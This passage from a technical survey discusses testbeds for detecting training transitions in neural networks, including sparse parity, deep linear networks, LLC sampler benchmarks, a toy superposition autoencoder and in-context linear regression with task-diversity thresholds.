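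This gives a possible date for the internal change in sparse parity. The date has some causal support because it depends on how the network responds to an intervention. It can't serve as an early warning, because each disturbed copy has to train until it generalizes, and Lin and Wang used about 3,700 copies per network. They also kept only the 24 of 508 runs that had a long plateau followed by a single, sharp rise to high accuracy, so a detector that does well on those runs may do worse on a typical run in the same setting.

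### Uses and limits as a testbed

Sparse parity mainly shows the weakness of detectors that rely on the loss. When every step uses fresh examples, the training and held-out losses are both flat during the plateau, so a rule based only on these curves can report the transition when it happens but can't give useful warning. In Barak and colleagues' wide networks with polynomial activation functions, however, the error fell steadily from the beginning, so these networks are a useful comparison for detectors designed for a plateau.

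When the transition happens depends on the training setup as much as on the task. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) changed only how the optimizer processes the hidden layer's gradient, and the networks generalized after a few epochs instead of after a long plateau. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, proved that a network can make up for a shortage of data, width, training time or luck with more of the others. With a small fixed dataset, wider networks succeeded more often, even though extra width hardly speeds up learning from fresh examples.

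Too little data can also prevent learning altogether, which gives experimenters a way to make negative runs. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) predicts quite accurately which combinations of dataset size and noise allow a network to learn sparse parity, but it doesn't predict the step at which learning happens.

A single parity task has only one subset to find, so it can't show whether a detector separates overlapping transitions. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) covers many parity tasks of different frequencies, and the fall in the combined loss is 22.6 times broader than the fall in the median task's loss.

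The plateau also depends on no single sign being correlated with the label, as is the case for uniform inputs. Suppose each sign is +1 with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5, and $k = 3$. The product of the label and a relevant sign then averages 0.04, compared with 0.0016 for an irrelevant sign, and roughly 10,000 examples are enough to tell them apart. Real data usually contain such correlations, so a detector that finds hidden progress on uniform inputs may have much less of it to find on real data.

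## Transitions with exact solutions: deep linear networks and small autoencoders

The theory of sparse parity gives roughly how long training takes, but not the step at which a particular network will solve the task. For a two-layer linear network, we can calculate that step from the starting weights. A linear network multiplies its input by a series of matrices, so it can represent only what a single matrix could. Its training is still nonlinear because each layer's gradient depends on the other layer's weights, and its loss can stay almost flat for a long time before it drops.

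Linear networks are also useful for checking estimates of the local learning coefficient (LLC), because mathematicians have worked out its exact value at these networks' minima.

### The learning curve of one mode

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) splits the task into modes. Each mode pairs an input pattern with its corresponding output pattern, and its strength $s$ measures how strongly the two are correlated. Under certain assumptions, the network learns each mode separately, through one effective weight in each layer, $w_1$ and $w_2$. The product $a = w_1w_2$ measures how much of the mode the network has learned, and learning is complete when $a = s$.

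Gradient descent on the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}(s-a)^2$ gives

$$\tau\frac{dw_1}{dt} = w_2(s-a), \qquad \tau\frac{dw_2}{dt} = w_1(s-a),$$

where $t$ counts training steps and $\tau$ is 1 divided by the learning rate. By the product rule, $a$ grows at the rate $(w_1^2 + w_2^2)(s-a)/\tau$. If the two weights are equal, each square equals $a$, and

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a).$$

Growth is slow at the start because $a$ is small, and slow at the end because $s-a$ is small. If the mode starts at $a_0$, the solution is

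$$a(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/a_0}.$$

Setting $a = s/2$ gives the half-rise time,

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\left(\frac{s}{a_0} - 1\right).$$

For $a_0 = 0.001$ and $\tau = 1$, a mode of strength 3 reaches its halfway point at $\ln(2999)/6 \approx 1.33$, and a mode of strength 1 at $\ln(999)/2 \approx 3.45$. With a learning rate of 0.001, one unit of time is 1,000 steps, so the halfway points fall at about steps 1,330 and 3,450. The next table follows a network that learns both modes. Its last column is the sum of the squares of the strength each mode has left to learn.

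| Time | Strong mode ($s=3$) | Weak mode ($s=1$) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 9.99 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.007 | 7.98 |
| 1.5 | 2.19 | 0.02 | 1.62 |
| 2 | 2.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 0.96 | 0.002 |

Even here, the date of the transition depends on what is measured. The weak mode reaches half its strength at 3.45, but its squared error halves earlier, at 3.01, because equal gains in strength reduce the squared error most when the error is large.

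The experimenter can also control how hard the two transitions are to tell apart. A mode takes $2.2\tau/s$ to go from 10% to 90% of its strength, whatever its initial strength. Lowering $a_0$ to 0.000001 moves the two half-rise times to 2.49 and 6.91, which doubles the gap between them without changing how long each rise takes. Modes of similar strength are much harder to separate. With strengths 1 and 1.1 and $a_0 = 0.001$, the half-rises are only 0.27 apart, and each rise takes 2 or more. Widening that gap to 2.2 would require an $a_0$ below $10^{-21}$.

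### When the formula fails

The formula assumes a small learning rate, updates on the whole training set, and inputs that are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The modes must also start separate in the hidden layer, with equal weights in the two layers. Saxe and colleagues give equations for several cases in which one of these conditions doesn't hold. For a mode with $s = 1$, $a_0 = 0.001$ and $\tau = 1$, these equations give quite different transition times.

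| Case | Half-rise time |
|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 3.45 |
| First weight starts at 1, second at 0.001 | 0.60 |
| Input variance of 4 along the mode | 2.76 |
| Three weight matrices instead of two | 9.1 |

Unequal starting weights do the most damage in relative terms. The difference $w_1^2 - w_2^2$ stays constant during training, so layers that start unequal never become equal. With $w_1 = 1$, the second weight immediately rises at full speed, and the plateau disappears. Small random weights usually avoid this problem because they make the total weight into the hidden layer about equal to the total weight out of it.

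With random starting weights, the modes are no longer separate and compete for hidden units. Saxe and colleagues simulated this with 32 input patterns whose outputs had a tree-like structure. The formula approximated the learning curves reasonably well, but the networks generally learned later than it predicted. A network with a tanh nonlinearity behaved similarly, though they warn that this similarity is probably specific to the task. Tanh is almost linear for small inputs, so the formula may describe the beginning of training in such a network and become inaccurate as the weights grow.

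An experimenter who wants to use the formula to get a reference date should therefore start the network with separate modes and equal layers. If the network starts with ordinary random weights, the date needs an error margin, which the experimenter can estimate by simulating the same network.

### Exact values of the LLC

Aoyagi (2024) derived a formula for the lowest LLC on the set of weights with which a linear network fits its target perfectly. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024), in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*, showed that this value is half the codimension of the set. The codimension is the number of independent constraints that the weights must satisfy to stay in the set.

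In a network with two 10-by-10 matrices, there are 200 weights, and the product of the matrices must equal a target matrix of rank 4. An ordinary bowl-shaped minimum in 200 dimensions would have an LLC of 100. But if the first matrix is invertible, the second can compensate for any small change to it. The first matrix then determines all 100 entries of the second, so the LLC is 50.

Now suppose both matrices have rank 4. Several families of solutions meet at this point, and the largest satisfies only 91 constraints, so the LLC is 45.5. The two networks compute exactly the same function but have different LLCs.

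For most models, half the codimension is only an upper bound on the LLC. The minimum of $w^4$, for example, has codimension 1, which gives a bound of 1/2, but its LLC is 1/4. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi call deep linear networks "mildly singular" because their LLC always equals this bound. Testing a method on linear networks therefore doesn't show how it handles the more extreme degeneracy that other networks may have.

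### A benchmark for the samplers

The LLC estimator's accuracy depends on its sampler, which is usually SGLD. Proofs that SGLD samples correctly normally assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with the weights. This assumption fails for a linear network with $N \geq 2$ layers, because its loss is a polynomial of degree $2N$ in the weights. The sampler's accuracy on these networks therefore has to be tested experimentally.

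Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, made an early attempt to answer this question, using linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. Their estimates agreed well with Aoyagi's formula. But they took the estimates at randomly chosen minima, while the formula gives the lowest LLC of any minimum. In the example above, an estimate of 45.5 at the first network would have matched the formula exactly, although the correct LLC there is 50. Furman and Lau acknowledged the difference and expected it to be small.

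Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) removed this problem in *From Global to Local* by constructing two types of minima whose own LLC they could calculate. At special minima, which are the most degenerate, all the matrices have the rank of the target and Aoyagi's formula applies. Generic minima come from matrices of random rank and are usually less degenerate. Calculating the LLC of a generic minimum requires solving a series of integer optimization problems, which becomes impractical for large networks. They therefore tested generic minima only in networks of up to about 10,000 parameters, but tested special minima at four sizes from 100,000 to 100 million parameters.

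Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers. Plain SGLD uses one step size for all weights. RMSProp-SGLD divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, and Adam-SGLD also averages recent gradients. SGHMC adds momentum and friction, and SGNHT adjusts the friction as it runs. They computed each estimate from the last tenth of a single 50,000-step chain and measured its relative error, $(\lambda - \hat\lambda)/\lambda$.

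At special minima in networks with 1 million parameters or more, RMSProp-SGLD and Adam-SGLD were accurate over a wider range of step sizes than the other methods, and their estimates varied less. Their advantage was less clear at 100,000 parameters, and it was smaller at 100 million than at 10 million.

The small networks, where both types of minimum were available, gave a different ranking.

| Sampler | Special minima | Generic minima |
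|---|---|---|
| SGLD | too low, widely spread | accurate |
| RMSProp-SGLD, Adam-SGLD | at most slightly too high | consistently too high |
| SGHMC, SGNHT | about right, more spread | accurate |

SGHMC and SGNHT performed best overall at this size. Nobody yet knows whether RMSProp-SGLD also overestimates the LLC at generic minima in large networks, because the exact values there take too much compute to calculate. Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for the overestimate.

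They also measured how often a sampler orders two LLCs correctly, since a researcher following a training run usually cares more about changes than absolute values. RMSProp-SGLD and Adam-SGLD again did well over a wider range of step sizes in the larger networks, and they started to get the order right at smaller step sizes than they needed for accurate values.

This result is encouraging for detecting whether the LLC rises or falls, but ordering these pairs is easier than finding a stage boundary. The pairs came from different networks, and in the 10-million class the width alone could vary from 500 to 2,000. But two neighbouring checkpoints of one network can have almost the same LLC. The plateau rule of Hoogland and colleagues also needs the slope of the LLC curve, and estimates of that slope can be wrong even when most pairs are in the right order.

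### How plain SGLD can look right and be wrong

Plain SGLD could reach an average error of zero on the benchmark, but at the step sizes where it did, a significant fraction of its runs diverged and returned no estimate. The average over the remaining runs is a poor guide to the accuracy of any one of them. For example, if half the runs diverge and the rest are evenly split between estimates 20% too high and 20% too low, the average error is zero even though every estimate is off by 20%.

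Plain SGLD can also return an ordinary-looking number that is inaccurate. RMSProp-SGLD fails visibly when the step size is too large. It produces large spikes in the loss and estimates far above the highest possible LLC, which is half the number of parameters, or it returns no number. Adam-SGLD gets worse gradually, as plain SGLD does, so Hitchcock and Hoogland consider RMSProp-SGLD easier to tune when the right answer is unknown.

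For stage detection, the most serious problem is that SGLD's error depends on how degenerate the minimum is. Its LLC estimates were accurate at generic minima but too low at special ones, and raising the step size mostly caused more runs to fail. If a network becomes more degenerate during training, the true LLC falls and the estimate may fall too far. The LLC curve would then exaggerate the change, and a plateau rule could put a stage boundary in the wrong place. The benchmark includes no training runs, so it can't show how often this happens.

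Hitchcock and Hoogland also tried SGLD and RMSProp-SGLD on a small language model, a four-layer attention-only transformer. They estimated the LLC of individual heads over the course of training, using four sampler step sizes, the largest 30 times the smallest. For the head whose curves they show, RMSProp-SGLD gave similar curves over a wider range of step sizes than SGLD did, with fewer spikes in the loss. This is evidence of stability but not of accuracy, because the true LLC of an attention head is unknown and a sampler with the same bias at every step size would also give similar curves.

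### An autoencoder with polygon solutions

The exact LLC values for linear networks are for final solutions. Testing whether the LLC changes when a network moves from one solution to another requires a model whose intermediate solutions are also understood. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied such a model in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. It is a small autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. Elhage and colleagues introduced it in 2022 to show how a network can store more features than it has dimensions.

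The version with the most results has six inputs and squeezes them through two hidden numbers:

$$\text{output} = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b).$$

In every example, one randomly chosen input has a value between 0 and 1, and the other five are zero. Each input $i$ has its own column $W_i$ of $W$, an arrow in the plane. If the nonzero input is $x_i$, output $j$ is $x_i(W_i\cdot W_j) + b_j$, or zero if that is negative.

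Two arrows at 90 degrees or more don't interfere, because their dot product is zero or negative. Four arrows at right angles therefore reproduce four inputs perfectly, and the network ignores the other two. When an ignored input appears, the squared error averages 1/3 (the mean of $x^2$). Each input appears a sixth of the time, so the two ignored inputs give a loss of $2/18 \approx 0.111$.

In the five-sided solution, the arrows have length 1.17 and each bias is −0.28. Neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart, and because this is less than 90, they interfere with each other. The negative bias suppresses much of this interference, but it also turns any input below about 0.21 into zero. The loss still drops to 0.069, because the network now leaves out only one input. With six arrows there is more interference, but the network represents every input, and the loss is 0.048.

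Chen and colleagues proved that these regular polygons are critical points, where the gradient of the loss is zero. For the 5-gon and 6-gon, the LLC is half the number of constraints on the model's 18 parameters. In the 6-gon, only a rotation of the whole figure is free, which leaves 17 constraints and an LLC of 8.5. In the 5-gon, the ignored input's arrow and bias can also vary, which frees three more parameters and lowers the LLC to 7. A variant of the 5-gon fixes those three parameters again by giving the ignored output a positive bias of exactly 1/12, so that it always makes a small constant guess.

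| Solution | Loss | Exact LLC | Estimated LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-gon | 0.111 | unknown | 5.3 |
| 5-gon | 0.069 | 7 | 7.7 |
| 5-gon with a constant guess | 0.062 | 8.5 | 9.9 |
| 6-gon | 0.048 | 8.5 | 9.0 |

The estimates are 6% to 17% too high where the exact value is available. They also differ by 0.9 between two solutions with the same LLC, although that difference is within the noise. The exact value for the 4-gon is missing because the second derivatives of the loss there depend on the direction of approach.

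These estimates required a lot of manual work. Chen and colleagues chose a separate SGLD step size for each group of solutions, from 0.0000005 to 0.00005, and discarded any chain that spent more than 5% of its samples below its starting loss, because such chains make the estimate too low. During a training run, nobody knows in advance which solution the network will visit, so they used one setting throughout. Some of the most degenerate 4-gons then got negative estimates, but the estimates were still in the right order.

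### How training moves between the polygons

In the first set of training runs, Chen and colleagues used 1,000 examples and started the network close to a 4-gon, with a little noise added to the weights. They chose this start to make transitions easier to see. About a quarter of the 30 seeds had a transition within 4,500 epochs. In those runs, the loss stayed on a plateau and then dropped suddenly to another plateau, and the arrangement of the arrows changed at the same time.

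In one of these runs, the network began at a 4-gon with one arrow switched off by a large negative bias. It then switched to a 4-gon with all four arrows working, and finally to the 5-gon. The losses of these three solutions are about 0.153, 0.104 and 0.069. The estimated LLC rose at each drop in the loss, as it did in every transition observed. A second set of 400 runs started from many different weights, and most of their plateaus were at the loss of a known solution.

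The arrows are a good independent reference for a stage detector because they show directly which solution the network is in. The runs that stayed where they started could serve as negatives, although some might have moved with more training. Chen and colleagues present the match between the loss, the arrows and the LLC on plots, but give no rule for placing boundaries and no count of false ones. They estimated the LLC every 30 epochs and smoothed it over six estimates, so the curve is too coarse to date a transition to within a few epochs.

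The exact LLC is available on both sides of only one observed transition, from the 5-gon to its variant with a constant guess, where it rises from 7 to 8.5. All the other listed transitions start from some version of the 4-gon, and for these the rise in LLC depends at least partly on estimates.

### Sample size is not training time

The same polygons allow a test of the free-energy formula, which predicts when a Bayesian learner will switch solutions as it gets more data. With its constant term included, the formula is

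$$F_n \approx nL + \lambda\log n + c,$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $c$ depends partly on the learner's initial preference for small weights. Going from the 5-gon to the 6-gon lowers the loss by 0.02055, raises the LLC by 1.5 and raises the constant by about 2.75. The two are equally good when

$$0.02055\,n = 1.5\log n + 2.75,$$

which gives $n \approx 601$.

Chen and colleagues checked this prediction by sampling directly from the posterior, with ten datasets at each size. The 6-gon overtook the 5-gon between 600 and 700 examples. This is strong evidence that the theory works in this model, because they calculated both the losses and the LLCs without fitting them to the samples. Without the constant, the predicted sample size would be about 445. Nobody can calculate that constant for a large network, so a similar prediction there would be much less precise.

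The training runs above all used 1,000 examples, a sample size at which the posterior clearly favors the 6-gon, yet none of them moved from the 5-gon to the 6-gon. Gradient descent has to follow a path between the two solutions, and a barrier may block it or make the move very rare. A Bayesian transition therefore doesn't guarantee a training transition, and the sample size at which it occurs can't be converted into a training step.

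Chen and colleagues hypothesize a weaker connection in the other direction, that whenever training moves between two solutions, a Bayesian learner would make the same move at some sample size. Their calculations support this for most of the transitions they saw and are inconclusive for two. But the predicted sample size for the move from a 4-gon to the 5-gon is only about 380, and they doubt that the formula describes the posterior accurately below 400.

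The hypothesis also does not easily explain a transition in which the LLC falls. If the loss and the LLC both fall, the new solution has lower free energy at every sample size, unless the constant outweighs both decreases. No such transition was observed in the autoencoder, but Hoogland and colleagues did observe this in transformers.

### From an accurate estimate to a stage boundary

Exact LLC values are best suited to testing the estimator. They can show that a sampler with particular settings recovers the right LLC at a known solution, and they exposed errors in plain SGLD that a plausible-looking curve would have hidden. But these values describe the minima at the end of the run. In a linear network, the plateau before a weak mode appears lies near a saddle, a critical point from which the loss still falls in some direction, so the exact values don't test the estimator on the plateaus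 where a detector would use it.

Even an error-free estimator would not show whether a plateau in the LLC marks a stage. The autoencoder provides some evidence that it does, because its plateaus match solutions that researchers had identified independently. But the autoencoder has 18 parameters and a short list of solutions, and no comparable list exists for a transformer. Most of the autoencoder's transitions also came from runs that started next to one of those solutions.

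The plateau rule could merge the transitions of two linear-network modes of similar strength even with perfect measurements, just as it could merge overlapping transitions in modular arithmetic. Measuring each mode separately from the weights would still give two transition times, because the experimenter knows which modes to measure.

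## In-context linear regression and the task-diversity threshold

The small autoencoder's solutions are polygons that are easy to see in its weights. A transformer's weights are much harder to read, but on in-context linear regression, researchers can recognize two of its solutions from its predictions alone, because each solution has an exact formula. "In-context" means that the network infers a rule from examples in its input, with no change to its weights.

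### The task and its two ideal predictors

Each sequence contains $K$ pairs $(x_k, y_k)$ that follow the same hidden rule. The rule, usually called the task, is a list of $D$ coefficients $w$, and

$$y_k = w\cdot x_k + \text{noise},$$

where the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. The transformer predicts every $y_k$ from $x_k$ and the pairs before it, and the loss is the squared error averaged over all positions.

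Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, limited the number of training tasks to $M$, called the task diversity. They drew the tasks from a normal distribution before training, and each training sequence used one of them with new inputs and new noise. The network could therefore memorize the tasks but not the sequences.

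The best predictor for these training sequences uses the whole list of tasks. It estimates $w$ as a weighted average,

$$\hat w = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j<k}\left(y_j - w^{(i)}\cdot x_j\right)^2\right),$$

so a task that fits the earlier pairs well gets more weight. This is the memorizing predictor. If tasks could instead be any draw from the normal distribution, the best predictor would be ridge regression,

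$$\hat w = \left(X^{\top}X + \sigma^2 I\right)^{-1}X^{\top}y,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the earlier inputs and $y$ lists their answers. Ridge regression is ordinary least squares with a pull towards zero, and it needs no list of tasks.

Suppose there is only one coefficient, $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, and the two training tasks are $w = 1$ and $w = -1$. The table gives both estimates of $w$ after contexts in which every input is 1 and every answer is the same.

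| Earlier pairs | Memorizing predictor | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| one pair, $y = 1$ | 0.999 | 0.80 |
| eight pairs, $y = 1$ | 1.000 | 0.97 |
| one pair, $y = 0.5$ | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| eight pairs, $y = 0.5$ | 1.000 | 0.48 |

The memorizing predictor is better than ridge regression if the answers come from the training task $w = 1$, especially after a single pair. If they come from a new task, $w = 0.5$, the memorizing predictor's estimate approaches the nearest task on the list, $w = 1$, as examples are added, while ridge regression's estimate gets closer to 0.5 with every example.

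### How many tasks it takes

Raventós and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 128 million sequences of up to 16 pairs each, with $D = 8$. When trained on up to about 64 tasks, the network matched the memorizing predictor, so it did well on those tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions moved gradually towards those of ridge regression.

To find a threshold in this gradual change, they varied the amount of training at each number of tasks. Up to $2^{14}$ (16,384) tasks, extra training made the network less like ridge regression, as one would expect, since more sequences per task should make memorizing easier. From $2^{15}$ (32,768) tasks onwards, extra training made it more like ridge regression, even though the memorizing predictor would have had a lower training loss. The threshold was the same whether they doubled the number of steps or the batch size.

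Raventós and colleagues tested a simple explanation, that the network stores the tasks imprecisely. They compared the transformer with a blurred memorizing predictor, which replaces each task with a cloud of similar ones. The transformer did better on new tasks, even though they chose the cloud width that worked best for the predictor on those tasks.

The threshold depends on the problem and on the network.

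| Change | Effect on the threshold |
|---|---|
| Dimension $D$ from 8 to 16 to 32 | rises from about $2^{14}$ to $2^{15}$ to $2^{16}$ |
| Four layers and half the width | falls to between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ |
| More weight decay | falls, but predictions get worse |
| Wider embedding | rises in the small network, no effect in the large one |
| More layers | rises in the small network |

This threshold is a number of tasks, found by comparing separate training runs. It doesn't correspond to any step within a run, so a detector that reads a single run can't be judged early or late against it. In a testbed, the threshold helps identify which runs are likely to contain a transition. Below it, a network may first approach ridge regression and then specialize in its training tasks, and this shift happens at a particular time in the run.

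### Theories of the threshold

An early paper, *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* (2023), proved a bound on the number of pretraining tasks that a single layer of linear attention needs. Linear attention leaves out the normalization step of ordinary attention, which makes its predictions simple enough to analyze.

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, calculated where its behaviour changes. They let the dimension grow without limit while keeping the ratio $\kappa = M/D$ fixed, and computed the gap between the error on new tasks and the error on training tasks. When contexts are long and training sequences are plentiful, the gap is

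$$\begin{cases}(1-\kappa)\left(1 + \dfrac{\rho}{1+\rho}\,c\right) & \text{if } \kappa < 1,\\[2mm] 0 & \text{if } \kappa > 1,\end{cases}$$

where $\rho$ is the noise variance and $c$ is the number of training sequences divided by the dimension times the context length. The change comes when there are as many tasks as dimensions. With almost no noise and 100 dimensions, 50 tasks leave a gap of about 0.5, which is half the variance of the answers. This fits a simple picture in which the 50 tasks span only half of the dimensions, and half of a typical new task lies outside them. Some steps of the derivation are heuristic, but simulations agree with the formula.

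In the transformers of Raventós and colleagues, the threshold grew in proportion to the dimension, as the theory predicts, but it was about 2,000 times the dimension, far higher than the theory's threshold. This is probably because the theory covers linear attention, which can't represent the memorizing predictor, whose weights are exponentials. The theory therefore explains when the training tasks cover the space of possible tasks, but not how a deeper network comes to use a general rule when it could memorize the training tasks.

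*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) uses a method from statistical physics to predict a similar crossover for two other types of learner, again in terms of the ratio of tasks to dimensions. In both, training on more tasks narrows the gap in accuracy between training tasks and new ones. A learner with fixed features becomes less accurate on the training tasks as this happens, while one that learns its features mainly becomes more accurate on new tasks.

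The number of tasks also does not fully measure their diversity. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) trained networks on tasks from a cap on a sphere and tested them on tasks from the opposite side. The networks generalized once the cap extended about 120 degrees from its centre, whatever the dimension. Training on many tasks from a narrow region would therefore not be enough for this kind of generalization.

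*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) finds two thresholds. The first arises because memorization slows down as tasks are added, while the circuit that generalizes takes about the same time to form however many tasks there are. The second probably comes from the network's limited capacity to store and retrieve tasks. If both apply to regression, longer training could shift the first threshold but not the second.

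Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, modelled the balance between the two predictors over training as well as over the number of tasks. After $N$ steps, the log-odds in favour of the memorizing predictor are

$$\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(M) - \Delta C(M).$$

Here $\Delta L$ is how much memorizing lowers the training loss, and $\Delta C$ is a penalty for its greater complexity. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. They fitted the constants $\alpha$ and $\gamma$, and a third inside $\Delta C$, to trained networks. For regression, the resulting mixture of the two predictors explained an average of 97% of the variance in the networks' predictions.

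Setting the log-odds to zero gives the step at which memorizing takes over,

$$N^* = \left(\frac{\Delta C(M)}{\gamma\,\Delta L(M)}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$ and doubling the number of tasks doubles the complexity penalty and halves the gain in loss. The ratio of penalty to gain then quadruples, and the takeover comes 16 times later. A threshold could appear simply because the takeover would come after training ends.

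This conflicts with the report by Raventós and colleagues that their small network, trained above its threshold, did not return to memorizing within two million steps. Wurgaft and colleagues did see a slow drift towards memorizing at high task diversity, but on a simpler task in which the network estimates the mix of balls in an urn. If regression networks drift the same way, runs above the threshold are budget-censored in Howe's sense. A safer negative run uses a new task for every sequence, so that there is no fixed list of tasks to memorize.

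### Networks that reach ridge regression and leave it

*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) offers a theory of how loss changes during a single training run. In its model, the training loss falls steadily whatever the number of tasks, but the test loss rises during training when there are few tasks and falls steadily when there are many.

When real transformers are trained on an intermediate number of tasks, the loss on new tasks falls and then rises. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) call this "transient ridge" and credit Panwar and colleagues (2024) with first observing it. Carroll's team trained a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million weights for 150,000 steps at each of 24 levels of task diversity. For some of these levels, the table gives the step at which the loss on new tasks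 was lowest.

| Tasks $M$ | Step of lowest loss on new tasks | Predictions at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | memorizing |
| 32 | 3,180 | memorizing |
| 64 | 9,200 | memorizing |
| 128 | 14,700 | memorizing |
| 256 | 29,700 | in between |
| 512 | 34,400 | ridge regression |
| 1,024 | 145,300 | ridge regression |

In the first four rows, this step is a usable reference date for the start of specialization. It is less useful in the lower rows, because every loss curve has a lowest point even if the network doesn't specialize. The network with 512 tasks reached its lowest point at step 34,400 but stayed close to ridge regression afterwards. A rule for dating the transition should therefore also require the loss to rise by a minimum amount after its lowest point. The table has only one run per row, so it can't show how much the dates vary between seeds.

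In Carroll and colleagues' network, the switch to ridge regression came between 128 and 362 tasks, roughly a hundred times fewer than in the large network of Raventós and colleagues. Carroll and colleagues used a shallower and wider network, less noise and a different learning-rate schedule. They also classified networks by their state at the end of training, whereas Raventós and colleagues looked for the number of tasks at which the effect of extra training reversed. An experimenter who needs runs on both sides of the threshold has to locate it again for each network.

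The middle of the transition is a separate date. Wurgaft and colleagues measure a network's position between the two predictors by

$$d_{\text{rel}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{d_{\text{ridge}} - d_{\text{mem}}}{d_{\text{between}}}\right),$$

where $d_{\text{ridge}}$ and $d_{\text{mem}}$ are the distances of the network's predictions from those of ridge regression and the memorizing predictor, and $d_{\text{between}}$ is the distance between the two predictors. The score is 0 at ridge regression, 1 at the memorizing predictor and 0.5 halfway. It is a progress measure that requires no analysis of the weights, though for the same reason it dates the change in behaviour and not in mechanism.

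How the transition's timing appears to scale with the number of tasks, $M$, depends on which event is used to date it. In the small network of Raventós and colleagues, the training step at which the network was closest to ridge regression grew as $M^{0.47}$, up to 1,024 tasks. In Carroll and colleagues' runs, going from 16 to 128 tasks delayed the lowest loss by a factor of 5.7, an exponent of about 0.84. On the urn task, the midpoint measured by Wurgaft and colleagues grew faster than $M$. These results don't have to conflict, since a network can begin to move away from ridge regression early and take much longer to get halfway through the transition.

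### The shape of the whole run

Carroll and colleagues also looked for the transition without using the formulas. At each of 2,203 checkpoints per run, they recorded the network's 16 predictions on each of 512 fixed sequences, giving 8,192 numbers per checkpoint. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, to all the runs together. The runs were directly comparable because the fixed sequences used the one task that all the task lists shared.

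The second component lined up with the difference between the memorizing predictor and ridge regression, although neither predictor was part of the analysis. Networks trained on few tasks moved straight to the memorizing predictor. As the number of tasks rose, their paths bent further towards ridge regression before reaching the memorizing predictor. Above the threshold, the networks moved to ridge regression and stayed there.

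This is reasonably good evidence that the choice between the two predictors is a main feature of training on this task. But the first two components explain only 27.5% of the variance, and the result depends on the spacing of the checkpoints. The method also produces smooth curves with turning points when applied to random walks, so Carroll and colleagues trust the turns only because the loss on new tasks turns at the same time. A detector that marked a boundary at every bend in such a plot would find false boundaries in a random walk.

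### Why ridge regression comes first

Carroll and colleagues explain the detour with the free-energy formula, whose trade-off between loss and the local learning coefficient (LLC) shifts towards loss as data accumulate. They distinguish three cases:

- With few tasks, memorizing has both a much lower loss and a lower LLC than ridge regression, so the network goes straight to it.
- With an intermediate number, memorizing still has the lower loss but now has the higher LLC. Ridge regression is favoured early and memorizing later.
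- With many tasks, memorizing lowers the loss only slightly and has a much higher LLC, so the network stays at ridge regression for as long as anyone trains it.

To test this, Carroll and colleagues estimated the LLC of the fully trained networks. Among the networks that memorized, the LLC rose with the number of tasks and passed the value for ridge regression at about the number where the detour begins. The difference in loss also shrank as expected. However, the LLC leveled off beyond 32 tasks, when storing a longer list should take more weights. They suspect these networks only partly implement the memorizing predictor.

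The account is harder to reconcile with the threshold itself. If training followed the formula, every network would eventually switch from ridge regression to memorizing, because memorizing always has a slightly lower loss. Too little training might explain why this doesn't happen, but in runs near the threshold, the loss on new tasks is lowest well before the end of training. The network may lack the capacity to memorize so many tasks, and smaller networks did have slightly lower thresholds. It may also lose its ability to reorganize late in training, or gradient descent may not follow the Bayesian formula. Carroll and colleagues leave the question open.

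For testing detectors, the LLC curves over training matter more than the final values. In some runs with task counts at the low end of the intermediate range, the LLC jumped up at about the step where the loss on new tasks was lowest, as the account predicts. In runs with more tasks, the jump was weaker or absent because the transition overlapped with a general fall in the LLC seen in all the runs. The models' predictions still showed a clear transition in many of these runs, so a detector that relied on the LLC curve could miss it.

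### Five stages when every task is new

Hoogland and colleagues trained their regression network on a new task with every sequence, so it had no fixed list of tasks to specialize in. Their setup was also much smaller, with about 52,000 weights, four coefficients per task and eight pairs per sequence. Their plateau rule divided the 500,000 training steps into five stages, LR1 to LR5.

| Stage | Steps | Change matched to it |
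|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | predictions approach zero whatever the context |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | the network learns to use the context |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | predictions get worse for unusually large inputs, and normalization weights collapse |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | both changes continue, and the collapse spreads to earlier layers |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | none found |

The LLC rose during LR1 and LR2 and fell during LR3 and LR4. All five seeds gave the same five stages at similar steps, so the boundaries are unlikely to be noise. The LLC was needed only for the later boundaries, because the first two are clearly visible in the loss.

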